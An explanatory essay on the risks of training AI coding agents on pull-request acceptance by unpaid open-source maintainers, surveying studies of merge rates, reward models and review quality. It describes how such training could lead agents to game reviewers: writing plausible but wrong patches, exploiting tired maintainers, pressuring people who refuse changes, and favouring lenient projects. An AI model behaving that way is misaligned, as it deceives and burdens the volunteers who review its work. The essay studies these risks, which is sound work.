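# Risks of training autonomous agents on acceptance signals from unpaid human reviewers

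## What is an acceptance signal, and how can an agent be trained on one?

An acceptance signal is a record of a person approving or refusing an AI agent's work, whether that work is a change to a whole program or a single line of code that a user accepts with a keystroke. A coding agent is an AI system, built around a large language model, that takes a task in ordinary language, reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and returns a finished change. Agents now send large numbers of these changes to open source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. People on those projects, many of them volunteers, accept or refuse each change, and every decision leaves an acceptance signal.

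Developers can train agents on these records, which contain judgments of real work and cover matters that automatic tests miss. The judgments also cost developers almost nothing, because other people make them. But this training could reinforce anything that gets a change accepted, not only good code. An agent might learn to write patches that look right but are wrong, to exploit tired reviewers, or to pressure people who reject its changes. How likely this is depends first on what the records contain and how developers use them in training.

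### The path of a pull request

An outside contributor cannot alter a project's code directly. On GitHub, the largest host of open source code, the contributor works on a copy and then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project can accept or refuse. It has a title, a description and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Programmers call the change itself a patch. In many projects, a server then runs automatic checks, known as continuous integration (CI), which build the program with the patch included and run the project's tests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found pull requests are more likely to be accepted when they pass these checks.

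Next, a maintainer, meaning a person with the right to accept or refuse changes to the project, reviews the request and may ask questions, demand revisions or correct the code by hand. The contributor, human or agent, can respond with a new version, and the exchange may go several rounds. Often there is no such exchange. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a study of 11,048 closed requests from coding agents, found that only 15.4% of the accepted ones had needed visible work from a reviewer (feedback or direct changes to the code).

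A maintainer can merge a pull request, which accepts it into the project's code, or close it without merging. A request can also stay open without a decision. To use these outcomes as data, someone has to choose how to label each one. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) counts a merge as acceptance and closure without a merge as rejection, so open requests fall in neither class. Rejections can also be hard to interpret. In the study of 11,048 requests, 33.1% of the rejected ones showed no observable reason for the decision.

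Maintainers formally decide what to merge, but how much scrutiny they give each pull request varies a good deal between projects. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of humans' requests. Some of the maintainers involved may have started the agent themselves and checked its work elsewhere. Other requests may have been merged without anyone reading them, and the record looks the same in either case. Maintainers also have little written guidance, since only 7 of 316 projects in the same study had a stated policy on contributions from agents.

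Most maintainers do this work unpaid. The most recent figure, 60%, comes from Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, which is based on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers. Tidelift's business includes paying maintainers, so it has an interest in the subject. In an earlier Tidelift survey, 60% of maintainers also considered themselves unpaid hobbyists, while 13% earned most or all of their income from the work. Wikipedia's editors and scientific journals' peer reviewers are also unpaid, and they would review an agent's work if it wrote articles or papers.

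### Reward and proxy

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more likely. This requires a way to score the model's answers, but no examples of correct ones.

For coding agents the usual scorer is a test suite. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a problem report from GitHub and a sealed-off copy of the project. The agent searches, edits and runs commands until it submits a patch. The reward is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails, less a penalty for attempts that drag on too long, and none of the steps in between earns anything. For each problem the model makes ten attempts, and the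 algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

Here δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. Suppose three of the ten attempts pass and none incurs a penalty. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each passing attempt has an advantage of roughly +1.5 and each failing one roughly −0.65. Training then makes every step of the passing attempts somewhat more likely and every step of the failing ones somewhat less likely, including steps that did not affect the outcome. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

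The open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was trained first on its own successful attempts and then with this method. Its first-try success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, rose from 11% to 39%. Newer agents have long since passed that figure, but the approach is still current. *CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) describes a system in which agents write both the tasks and the tests from existing source code. The system produced 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 open source codebases, and training on them improved a recent model on all five benchmarks tested.

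Passing the tests is an imperfect proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the developer wants, which is a correct and useful patch. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-RM* that tests from real projects are often too specific, and that some are unrelated to the issue they are supposed to check. A patch that breaks only behaviour the tests don't cover will still pass.

A merge is a different proxy for the same thing. In the formula above, replacing "the patch passed the tests" with "a maintainer merged the request" changes only the source of the 1 or 0, but the source matters. A test suite runs the code but doesn't detect clumsy design or a function that the project already has under another name. A maintainer can notice both but may never run the code, and also reads the title, description and replies, which the agent writes.

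There are four broad ways for acceptance to shape an agent. They differ in how close the agent comes to the person who decides.

### Imitating patches that people merged

The most cautious training method uses only past decisions. GitHub holds millions of merged pull requests, each pairing a description of a problem with a change that a person approved. A model can train on these without sending maintainers anything.

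Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, built a dataset called Clean-PR in this way. They began with 16.4 million pull requests from about 274,000 projects and discarded most of them. Some 38% changed no core source code, 25% appeared to come from bots and 24.5% had never been merged (a request could fall into more than one group). For the rest, they rebuilt the affected files before and after the change, and rewrote the change as search-and-replace instructions. They applied these instructions to the old files and kept the example only if the result matched the new files exactly. Where a request cited a bug report only by number, they added the report's text so that the example included the problem as well as the solution.

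That left just over 3 million examples. Zhu and colleagues then dropped changes that touched more than five core files, limited format and length, and took at most 2,000 requests from any one project, leaving about 2 million requests in 12 programming languages. The model learned to reproduce the merged change when given the problem and the code. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified with this training followed by fine-tuning, compared with 17.6% with fine-tuning alone.

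This method trains the agent to imitate merged requests, without using a reward. Refused requests are left out of the training data, so the agent learns nothing from their refusal.

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) turned the same kind of archive into a reward. The model reads a problem from a project's history, reasons about it and writes a complete patch in one pass. A simple rule then scores the patch by its similarity to the one the developers accepted, without running tests or involving a human reviewer. The trained model, based on Llama 3, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. It also improved on tasks outside the training data, including general language understanding, whereas a comparison model trained by plain imitation got worse on average.

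SWE-RL rewards a patch for resembling one that a person approved, and Clean-PR teaches a model to write more patches like those people approved. A reward based on tests depends instead on what the patch does when it runs. Suppose a function crashes on negative numbers, and the merged patch adds a check at the top of the function. An agent that puts an equally good check in the code that calls the function may pass every test but earn a low similarity score, because its patch shares little text with the merged one. Another agent might reproduce the merged patch exactly except for one reversed comparison sign. Its similarity score would be close to perfect, but the program would still crash.

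In both systems, maintainers had merged the human version years before training began, so the model could not affect their decision, even through the wording of a description. Training on an archive can pass on the habits and mistakes of past reviewers, but it gives the model no practice in influencing a live reviewer.

### Predicting acceptance and rewarding the prediction

An archive contains no decision on a patch that nobody has reviewed. To score new work, a developer can train a second model on past decisions to estimate how likely a person is to accept a given piece of work, and use that estimate as the reward. This second model is usually called a reward model or critic. It produces a score in about a second and can run continuously, so an agent can make millions of attempts against it.

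Much depends on what the critic learns to detect. Pansuriya and colleagues tried to predict merges using only what is visible when a request opens, such as the length of its text, the size of the change, the popularity of the project and the hour of the day. Their predictors never analysed what the code did. In the best one, the lengths of the description and title counted for more than most measures of the change itself. Its predictions were weak. It was right for 92.0% of requests, but 91.8% of the requests in the data had merged, so always predicting a merge would have been almost as accurate. The AUC is a better measure because it gives the probability that the predictor ranks a random accepted request above a random rejected one. This predictor's AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

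Pansuriya and colleagues warn that these associations do not explain why reviewers decide as they do. They also did not train an agent on the predictor. Still, an agent rewarded by such a model could raise its score by writing longer descriptions without improving its code.

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to training an agent on real acceptance signals. The researchers work on OpenHands, an open source platform for coding agents, and had records of about 38,000 conversations between agents and users, which they split into about 152,000 units of work. Only 6% of the units were linked to a pull request with a known outcome. They acknowledge that the label was also crude, because several conversations may contribute to one pull request, and a user may discard the agent's code, write a fix by hand and then merge, in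 which case the agent gets the credit.

They therefore tried a second label, code survival, the share of lines from one unit of work that remain in the final merged change. If an agent writes 200 lines and 150 are still there at the merge, survival is 0.75. The critic trained on merges reached an AUC of 0.64 at best, and the one trained on survival reached 0.69. Critics trained only on benchmark problems, where success means passing tests, scored 0.48 on merges and 0.45 on survival, no better than guessing, so training on test results did not teach them to predict which code people would keep.

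Wang and colleagues propose their critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but the experiments they report use it for selection instead. In one, the critic picked the best of eight attempts at a problem. On benchmark problems that agents solved in some attempts but not others, the survival critic's pick was correct 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random pick. In another, the critic chose examples for fine-tuning, which raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified only from 46.6% to 47.8%. Fine-tuning instead on work whose code had survived intact raised the score to 50.4%. Wang and colleagues also warn that relying on the critic alone could lead to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

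Shum and colleagues went further and used a critic's score as the reward, though their labels came from tests, not people. Their critic reads a full record of the agent's work and answers YES or NO to whether the problem is solved. The reward is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO gives 0.75. Training with both the critic and test results improved the agent by 3 percentage points over training with test results alone.

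They also found that a critic can be good at choosing the best of several attempts and still be unsuitable as a source of reward. Two early versions were almost equally good at choosing, but training on the first produced steady improvement, while training on the second became unstable and collapsed. The first had an AUC of 0.76 and the second 0.67, and the second was also far more often confident and wrong. Wang and colleagues' best merge critic scored lower than both, at 0.64. The figures come from different data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to doubt that today's predictions of acceptance are accurate enough to train on safely.

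### Training on live decisions

In online training, the developer releases a model, records how people respond to its work, updates the model on those responses without using a critic, and releases the new version, then repeats the process. The simplest example is an experiment with a code editor's autocomplete, described in RLinf's guide *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as refused if the user types something else or ten seconds pass without a Tab. The result serves directly as the reward. Some commercial assistants already learn from their users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case where new versions are released as often as every five hours.

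The cycle would be slower with pull requests. An agent would open requests across many projects, and the developer's software would wait for each to merge or close and pass the outcomes to the training algorithm. The updated agent would then open the next batch. A decision might take minutes or months, and the developer would need a rule for requests that nobody answers. Counting silence as refusal would give the agent an incentive to press people for an answer.

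Comparing attempts is a harder problem. The method that Golubev and colleagues used depends on ten attempts at the same task, but a maintainer normally sees one request and makes one decision. Unless the operator submits many versions of the same fix to one project, the algorithm has to compare requests sent to different projects, where an easy issue or a lenient maintainer can raise the reward as much as a good patch can. This distortion is large. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that the outcomes of agents' requests vary with the receiving project even more than the outcomes of human requests do. An agent trained on such a reward could therefore do well by learning which projects accept requests most readily.

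No developer appears to have stated publicly that it rewards agents for live merges by outside maintainers. The nearest case is the OpenHands critic, but Wang and colleagues trained it on stored records, and in the setting they describe, the agent's own user reviews the work and decides what to merge. Rewarding agents for live merges by outside volunteers is still a foreseeable step, because anyone can collect merge decisions on public projects, agents already send merge requests, and developers already run the same training cycle on the reactions of paying users.

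### Selection without retraining

Acceptance can also shape an agent whose underlying model never changes. Most agents work from a written prompt, and many keep notes from one task to the next. An operator who tries several prompts or sets of notes and keeps those with the best merge rate is selecting for acceptance as a training algorithm would, but more slowly and without needing access to the model.

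*Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates a gentle version that uses past decisions. The agent attempts a change from a project's history without seeing the answer. It then compares its attempt with the version the project's experts accepted, and records what it got wrong in a growing document of advice on matters such as naming, preferred internal functions and error handling. After 24 such exercises, the agent attempted seven later tasks. In the most favourable of four set-ups, the overlap between the files it changed and those the experts had changed rose from 61% to 80%. In another set-up, the overlap did not change. Seven tasks from one company-internal project are weak evidence, but the method requires only a commercial model and a project's history.

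Live merges can steer an operator's choices in the same way. The blog post *I Sent 240 PRs to Open Source Repos Using an AI Agent* (zk0x, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that its pseudonymous author ran on GitHub in May 2026 to look for issues with cash bounties. Within about a week, the agent had sent 240 pull requests to more than 30 projects. Maintainers merged 72 and rejected 90, and the other 78 had neither outcome. Three projects accounted for 82% of the merges. The author concluded that sending requests everywhere is close to useless and that the figures point to a better strategy, which others could copy. The clearest pattern in the figures is that merges were concentrated in a few projects, and an operator can act on it by changing where the agent sends requests, without improving the code.

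This kind of selection requires many reviews. Suppose one prompt gets 15 merges from 50 requests and another gets 20 from 50. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. To tell a true merge rate of 30% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence, the operator would need about 350 requests for each prompt, each sent to a maintainer.

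## How well does a merge show that a patch is good?

Each of these methods treats a maintainer's decision as a measure of the patch's quality. But a maintainer may merge a patch that is faulty or useless (a false acceptance) or refuse one that is correct and useful (a false refusal). Training on these errors rewards the agent for bad patches or penalises it for good ones. If false refusals are common, the agent learns more about a project's habits than about writing code.

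How much a merge shows also depends on what arrives for review. Let g be the share of submitted patches that are good, a the share of good patches that maintainers merge, and b the share of bad patches that they merge. Then:

share of merged patches that are good = a·g / (a·g + b·(1 − g))

If maintainers merge 80% of good patches and 30% of bad ones, and 60% of submissions are good, then 80% of the merged patches are good. If only 20% of submissions are good, that figure falls to 40%, even though the maintainers judge just as well. There is a good deal of evidence on each part of this calculation, but researchers have mostly studied the rejection of good patches and the merging of bad ones separately and on different samples, so nobody can yet calculate the figure for agents' pull requests.

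### What the merge rates count

Much of that evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. An early release held 932,791 pull requests from the first seven months of 2025, and a later version holds 2.7 million. Researchers usually keep only projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users give stars to projects they like). In the early release, that leaves 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that 71.5% of these had been merged, 21.6% had been closed without being merged and 6.9% were still open.

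The rates differ widely among the five agents in the data: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cognition's Devin and Cursor. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* gives rates over all requests, including open ones. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) excludes open requests and adds a comparison group of requests from people.

| Author of the code | Requests | Merged, of all requests (*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*) | Merged, of decided requests (Nakashima and colleagues) |
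|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| People | – | – | 82.6% |

Copilot's merge rate is 12 percentage points higher when unanswered pull requests are left out of the calculation, so a developer's choice about how to count them can change the rate as much as a real improvement in the agent.

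Merge rates also vary by type of task. Across the agents, 84% of documentation changes and 79% of changes to automatic checks merged, compared with 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. This doesn't show that agents write better documentation than bug fixes, because a clumsy paragraph in a manual breaks nothing and a maintainer can judge it in one reading. The type of task also doesn't explain the gaps between agents, since 82% of Codex's bug fixes merged and only 42% of Copilot's.

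Part of that gap comes from who merges the work. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 pull requests meant to make software faster, sent by the same five agents and Google's Jules to 582 projects. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code normally open a request from the account of the person running the agent. That person also did the merging for 81% of Codex's merged requests, 95% of Cursor's and 84% of Claude Code's. Copilot, Devin and Jules use bot accounts, so somebody else has to accept their work. A high merge rate for Codex therefore partly reflects people approving changes they asked for themselves, which is poor evidence of how an outside volunteer would judge the same patch.

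The agents in AIDev also date from 2025, and newer ones write much better code, so the exact rates will have changed. But self-merging and unanswered requests do not depend on how capable the agent is.

### Refusals of good patches

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, two annotators independently classified 353 refused pull requests and found a clear technical failure, such as a broken test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work, in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, going stale or being only a test. The rest had no visible reason for refusal.

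*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* classified a sample of 600 refused pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible. The largest group, 228 requests, had closed without meaningful human involvement. Another 142 duplicated existing work and 99 had failed the project's builds or tests, while only 34 were classed as incorrect or incomplete code. A duplicate may contain the right fix, because its refusal shows only that another version already existed.

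Nakashima and colleagues examined 654 refused requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people, and found no explanation in 67.9% of them. The share was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for people, so unexplained refusal is mostly an old habit of open source projects rather than special treatment of AI. The overall figure is about twice the one for the 353 refusals, at least partly because the methods differed. The smaller figure comes from a sample that left out requests without human comments, and its annotators also accepted a failed automatic check as a reason, while Nakashima and colleagues looked for the reason in the review discussion.

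Some recorded refusals involve no decision by a maintainer. Devin closes its own requests after seven days without activity, and inactivity accounts for 32.1% of Devin's refusals in the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read. Other requests were never meant to be merged. One person said theirs was just an experiment to see how Copilot would cope. A training algorithm that scores every closed request as 0 would treat both kinds as bad code.

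Two pull requests to crewAI, an open source framework for building agents, come close to a controlled comparison. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, added the same tool results to a prompt twice. A comment generated by AI reviewers appeared from a maintainer's account two minutes later, but nobody approved the request, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. Qi and colleagues report two more cases in which the project did not merge a performance fix from Devin but later merged the same deletion from a person.

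Projects also refuse pull requests because of rules about AI, or because a change merely looks AI-generated. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", a word for low-quality generated content. It found 1,786 in 76 projects up to July 2026, with more than 300 in each of the last three months. Only 11 were merged, and half of the rest were closed within about six hours.

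Raskin and colleagues then recorded the reasons that maintainers gave, allowing more than one for each request. The most common entry was no reason, at 439 requests or about a quarter, which does not support their statement that most of these refusals carry no reason. Two projects, the machine learning library Transformers and the Python library Click, supplied 339 of the 439. In the other projects, about one flagged request in ten went unexplained. Maintainers cited the project's AI policy in 141 cases, and in 117 the only reason they gave was that the work looked AI-generated. In 64 cases they said that the patch did not fix the problem, and in 42 that it did not build.

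Raskin and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain the silence, though a policy of not replying or a private discussion would look the same. The search could find only projects that use these particular words, so the true number of such refusals is higher. The label also records a maintainer's belief, which may be wrong. Only 13.9% of the authors had disclosed at the outset that they used AI, and some of the others may have been inexperienced people writing poor code by hand.

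An unexplained refusal can still be correct. Qi and colleagues studied 480 refused performance fixes, of which 61% had no stated reason. Reviewers had asked for a measurement in only 3%. The researchers took 30 refused fixes whose authors had reported a measurement and tried to reproduce the result by running the old and new code on the same task. Of the 23 that would run, 6 achieved at least half the claimed improvement, 4 achieved a smaller improvement, and 13 left performance unchanged or made it worse. One fix was supposed to make a function two to seven times faster but slowed it down at every input size. For 16 of the 23, however, an AI agent had to construct the test workload, which may not match the conditions the original author had in mind. The results suggest that many of these refusals were correct, but they are not evidence that the maintainers knew the fixes were ineffective.

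### Merges of bad patches

False acceptances are harder to count because a merged fault may stay hidden until someone runs the code in a way that triggers it. Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged performance fixes. They built the versions of the program before and after each fix, ran the same operation at three sizes, and repeated each measurement 12 times per version. A fix passed if it cut running time by at least 5%, the reduction was statistically significant, and it reached any figure its author had promised. Eighteen passed, three made the program faster but fell short of the promised figure, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower.

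The researchers also generated tests for every changed line and compared the old and new outputs. Of the 30 fixes, 14 changed the program's behavior in a way that their descriptions did not mention. In ten of these, the new code gave a different answer from the old code, or failed when the old code had not, on inputs within the function's normal use. One patch made a list search faster, but the search missed some entries if they had been added in descending order. Another changed a permission system so that a failed check on one role overrode a permission that the role should have inherited.

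The tests that came with the patches would not have revealed the problem. In 17 of the 28 cases where they ran on the old code, they passed there too, so they could not show whether the fix was present. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to rebuild and measure, which favours small changes whose gains are easily lost. The rate of 9 in 30 may therefore be too high for performance fixes in general, and performance is unusually hard to judge by reading. The refused and merged samples also followed different rules, so comparing 6 in 23 with 18 in 30 would not show how well maintainers distinguish good fixes from bad.

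Some of these merges involved hardly any review. Operators themselves merged 209 fixes within an hour, and 97% of those have no human comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening the request. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. It checks the store but never puts anything in it, so the program still repeats the calculation.

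The evidence on ordinary bug fixes is less worrying. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied 1,210 merged fixes by agents in 206 Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for known bad patterns, on each project before and after the merge, and found new problems in 190 of the fixes, about one in six. Of the 1,190 problems, 1,059 were "code smells" such as repeated text or overcomplicated functions, which make code harder to maintain but do not break it. Another 83 were passages that deserve a security check. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube placed 41 of those in its most severe class. The most common bug was a call to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a Python program.

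Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of quality, but their data support only a weaker claim. SonarQube found no new issues in five of every six merged fixes, and without a matching sample of human fixes, there is no way to tell whether one in six is unusual. The scan also doesn't show whether a patch fixed the bug it was written for.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded when and why later changes altered or removed it. Overall, later changes replaced agents' lines about as often as people's. But corrective changes affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%), and bug fixes accounted for most of the difference. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines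 and 2.7% of people's.

Reverts, which undo a change completely, are less clear evidence of a bad merge than they might seem. Xia and Miller estimated a 42% higher revert rate for agents' lines, but reverts are rare and the interval runs from 43% lower to more than three times as high, so the data don't show whether agents' lines are reverted more or less often. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because a project may undo a change due to a redesign rather than a defect.

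The same results apply to code survival, the alternative label that the OpenHands researchers tried and measured up to the merge. Tracking survival past the merge would not by itself reveal the extra faults, because agents' lines lasted about as long as people's but needed more bug fixes. A developer would have to check why each line changed. Corrections to both agents' and people's code were most frequent in the first few weeks, so waiting a month or two before assigning the reward would catch many of them, though not all.

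Xia and Miller also asked why agents' code needed more upkeep in some projects than in others. The clearest factor was the share of requests that a project merged without review. Each additional 10 percentage points in that share went with about 6% more upkeep for agents' code relative to people's. The link only just reaches statistical significance, and the six project characteristics they tested explain 6% of the variation between them. One would expect such a link if review catches faults, but projects that merge more requests without review may differ in other ways too.

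A merged patch may also differ from the one the agent wrote. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had written without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the first group and 91.0% of the second. Of the merged Claude Code requests, 45.1% needed changes first, most often bug fixes, which appeared in 47.7% of the revised requests. The developers' own requests needed revision almost as often, but for training, a reward attached to the agent's first version would give the agent credit for code in which somebody later fixed a bug.

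### What else predicts a merge

Researchers knew long before coding agents that acceptance depends on more than the patch. In 2014, Tsay and colleagues analysed 659,501 pull requests. According to Qi and colleagues' summary of the result, an author's earlier dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. In 2021, Wyrich and colleagues found that projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people.

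Recent data show a similar gap. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent requests, nearly all from Devin, with 953 human ones in the same five projects during the first half of 2025. Projects merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the people's. That looks like the old prejudice against bots, but the steps in between tell a more complicated story:

- Somebody other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's.
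- Once a request had that approval, the two groups merged almost equally often, at 95% and 96%.
- Without it, 12% of the agents' requests merged and 61% of the people's. In most of those human cases the authors merged their own work, which a bot account usually cannot do.

Counting only merges by someone other than the author gives a merge rate of 39% for agents and 35% for people. Much of the difference in merge rates therefore comes from permissions. The gap in approvals remains, and the data cannot show whether it reflects worse patches or less trust.

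An agent's standing with a project matters, much as a person's does. In the full set of performance fixes, projects that had never received a request from the agent merged 37% of its fixes, while those that had already merged 20 or more of its requests merged 70%. The difference was larger when projects were grouped by the share of all agents' requests they had previously merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% accepted 33% of the new fixes, and those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. These are associations, and when an agent's operator merges the agent's requests, they partly reflect the operator's habits. They agree with the earlier finding that agents' outcomes depend heavily on the receiving project.

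Changing a test made no visible difference to whether a fix was merged. Of the fixes that changed a test, 55% were merged, compared with 58% of those that didn't. Nachuma and Zibran, who looked at all kinds of tasks, also found that adding tests had no independent effect. On these figures, a reward for merges would give an agent little reason to write tests. Measurements were reported for 15% of merged fixes and 20% of refused ones, but that difference mostly reflects which agents report measurements.

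The length of a request's description may affect its chance of being merged less than the overall figures suggest. Pansuriya and colleagues' predictor relied heavily on length, and among performance fixes, refused requests had a median of 271 words, against 97 for merged ones. But Codex writes descriptions of about 40 words and has a high merge rate, while Copilot and Devin write several hundred and have lower ones. Within each of these three agents, length had no detectable relation to the outcome. A model trained to predict merges from such data could wrongly treat an agent's writing style as a cause of acceptance.

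The strongest signal Nachuma and Zibran found was whether a request received a review at all. Maintainers probably choose to review requests that already look promising, so this signal is less informative than it sounds. Large changes did worse, as did requests whose authors rewrote the change history during the review, which makes it hard for a reviewer to see what is new.

### What maintainers notice and tests miss

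The case for learning from merges is that maintainers judge things no test covers. Li and colleagues argue that maintainers reject agents' patches mainly because the code lacks "organicity", or fit with the project. Such code ignores local conventions, rebuilds existing functions, or crosses boundaries between parts of the program. Li and colleagues give no count of refusals to support this, and the studies of refused requests point to many other causes. Their own small experiment does show one form of the problem, excess length, which a test suite would not detect. Without notes on the project's past, their agent's patches were on average 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as the experts' versions, depending on the set-up. With notes, they were 1.6 to 2.2 times as long.

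Maintainers used the same kind of knowledge when they refused individual patches. Copilot submitted a patch to GitButler, a tool for managing changes to code, that added a service to remember a user's name and email so that the program would not keep looking them up. The patch included a test to show that the service worked. A maintainer closed the request within 90 minutes, pointing out that the project's query system already had this feature built in. In another project, Copilot cut a program's loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some of the work until the first start-up command. The maintainer replied that every session runs that command, so users would wait just as long.

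Some evidence also suggests that merges follow differences visible in the code. Qi and colleagues paired 40 merged fixes with 40 refused ones from the same project and the same agent, hid the outcomes, and asked a language model which of each pair it would merge. It chose the merged one 33 times, usually because that patch was easier to read or added less new machinery. The merged versions may include improvements made during review, and the model may have seen the pull requests in its training data. Even so, the result is hard to explain if merges within a project are arbitrary.

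METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports the most direct comparison between maintainers' decisions and test results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, and those in the main analysis had all passed the benchmark's tests. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. After adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers, METR found that they would have merged only about half of the passing patches. Some objections concerned style and project standards, but reviewers also found that some passing patches broke other code or did not solve the reported problem.

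The newest model in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and each model had one attempt with no chance to respond to feedback, so current agents might do considerably better. Whatever the exact share, patches that passed the tests could still have serious faults that an attentive maintainer could find. But these maintainers received hourly pay and a bonus for careful reviews, which few volunteers get.

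The adjustment shows how uncertain a single decision is. METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would score 50. The maintainers may have been stricter than usual because they had no automatic checks to consult and were looking at old problems. They also rated most of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. If the reward is either 1 or 0, a rejected patch that needs only finishing touches gets the same 0 as a useless one, and at METR's rate about one in three patches that a project had already merged would get 0 on a second review.

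## Why would rewarding merges teach anything besides writing good patches?

Training on merges strengthens whatever raises the share of an agent's pull requests that maintainers accept. Writing more correct patches does that, but so does getting maintainers to accept more of the patches, correct or not. A small model shows how the two compare. Let q be the chance that a patch is correct, a1 the chance that a maintainer merges a correct patch, and a0 the chance that a maintainer merges a wrong one. These are the g, a and b of the earlier formula, except that the agent's behaviour can now change all three. The merge rate is:

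M = q·a1 + (1 − q)·a0

Suppose half of an agent's patches are correct, and maintainers merge 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 submissions, they merge 40 correct patches and 10 wrong ones, so M is 0.50. The table compares this baseline with two ways of raising M.

| Agent | q | a1 | a0 | M | Correct merges per 100 | Wrong merges per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 40 | 10 |
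| Better engineering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 48 | 8 |
| Better persuasion | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 45 | 25 |

The persuasive agent writes no better code than it did at the start, yet it earns more reward than the better engineer, and wrong merges rise from 10 to 25. The numbers are invented, and persuasion earns more partly because the example assumes larger changes for it than for engineering. Still, to reach a reward of 0.70 through engineering alone, the agent would have to raise its share of correct patches from 50% to 83%.

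Under the formula, raising the share of correct patches by one percentage point adds a1 − a0 points to the merge rate, which is 0.6 of a point at the start. That difference measures how well maintainers tell good patches from bad. The worse they are at it, the less an agent gains from writing correct patches, and it gains nothing if they merge both kinds equally often. Persuasion can itself reduce the difference, to 0.4 in the example, so an agent that has learned to persuade maintainers has less to gain from learning to write correct patches.

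If 95% of an agent's patches are correct, raising the acceptance rate of its wrong patches by one percentage point raises its overall merge rate by only 0.05 points, while the same increase for correct patches raises it by 0.95 points. Greater skill therefore removes most of the incentive to fool reviewers into accepting wrong patches, but the agent still gains from getting correct ones accepted. Often that is harmless, as when a clear description helps a maintainer recognise a good fix. But maintainers also refuse correct patches because they duplicate other work or because nobody wants the change, and the same reward encourages the agent to press maintainers to accept those patches anyway.

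### Errors that an agent can learn to cause

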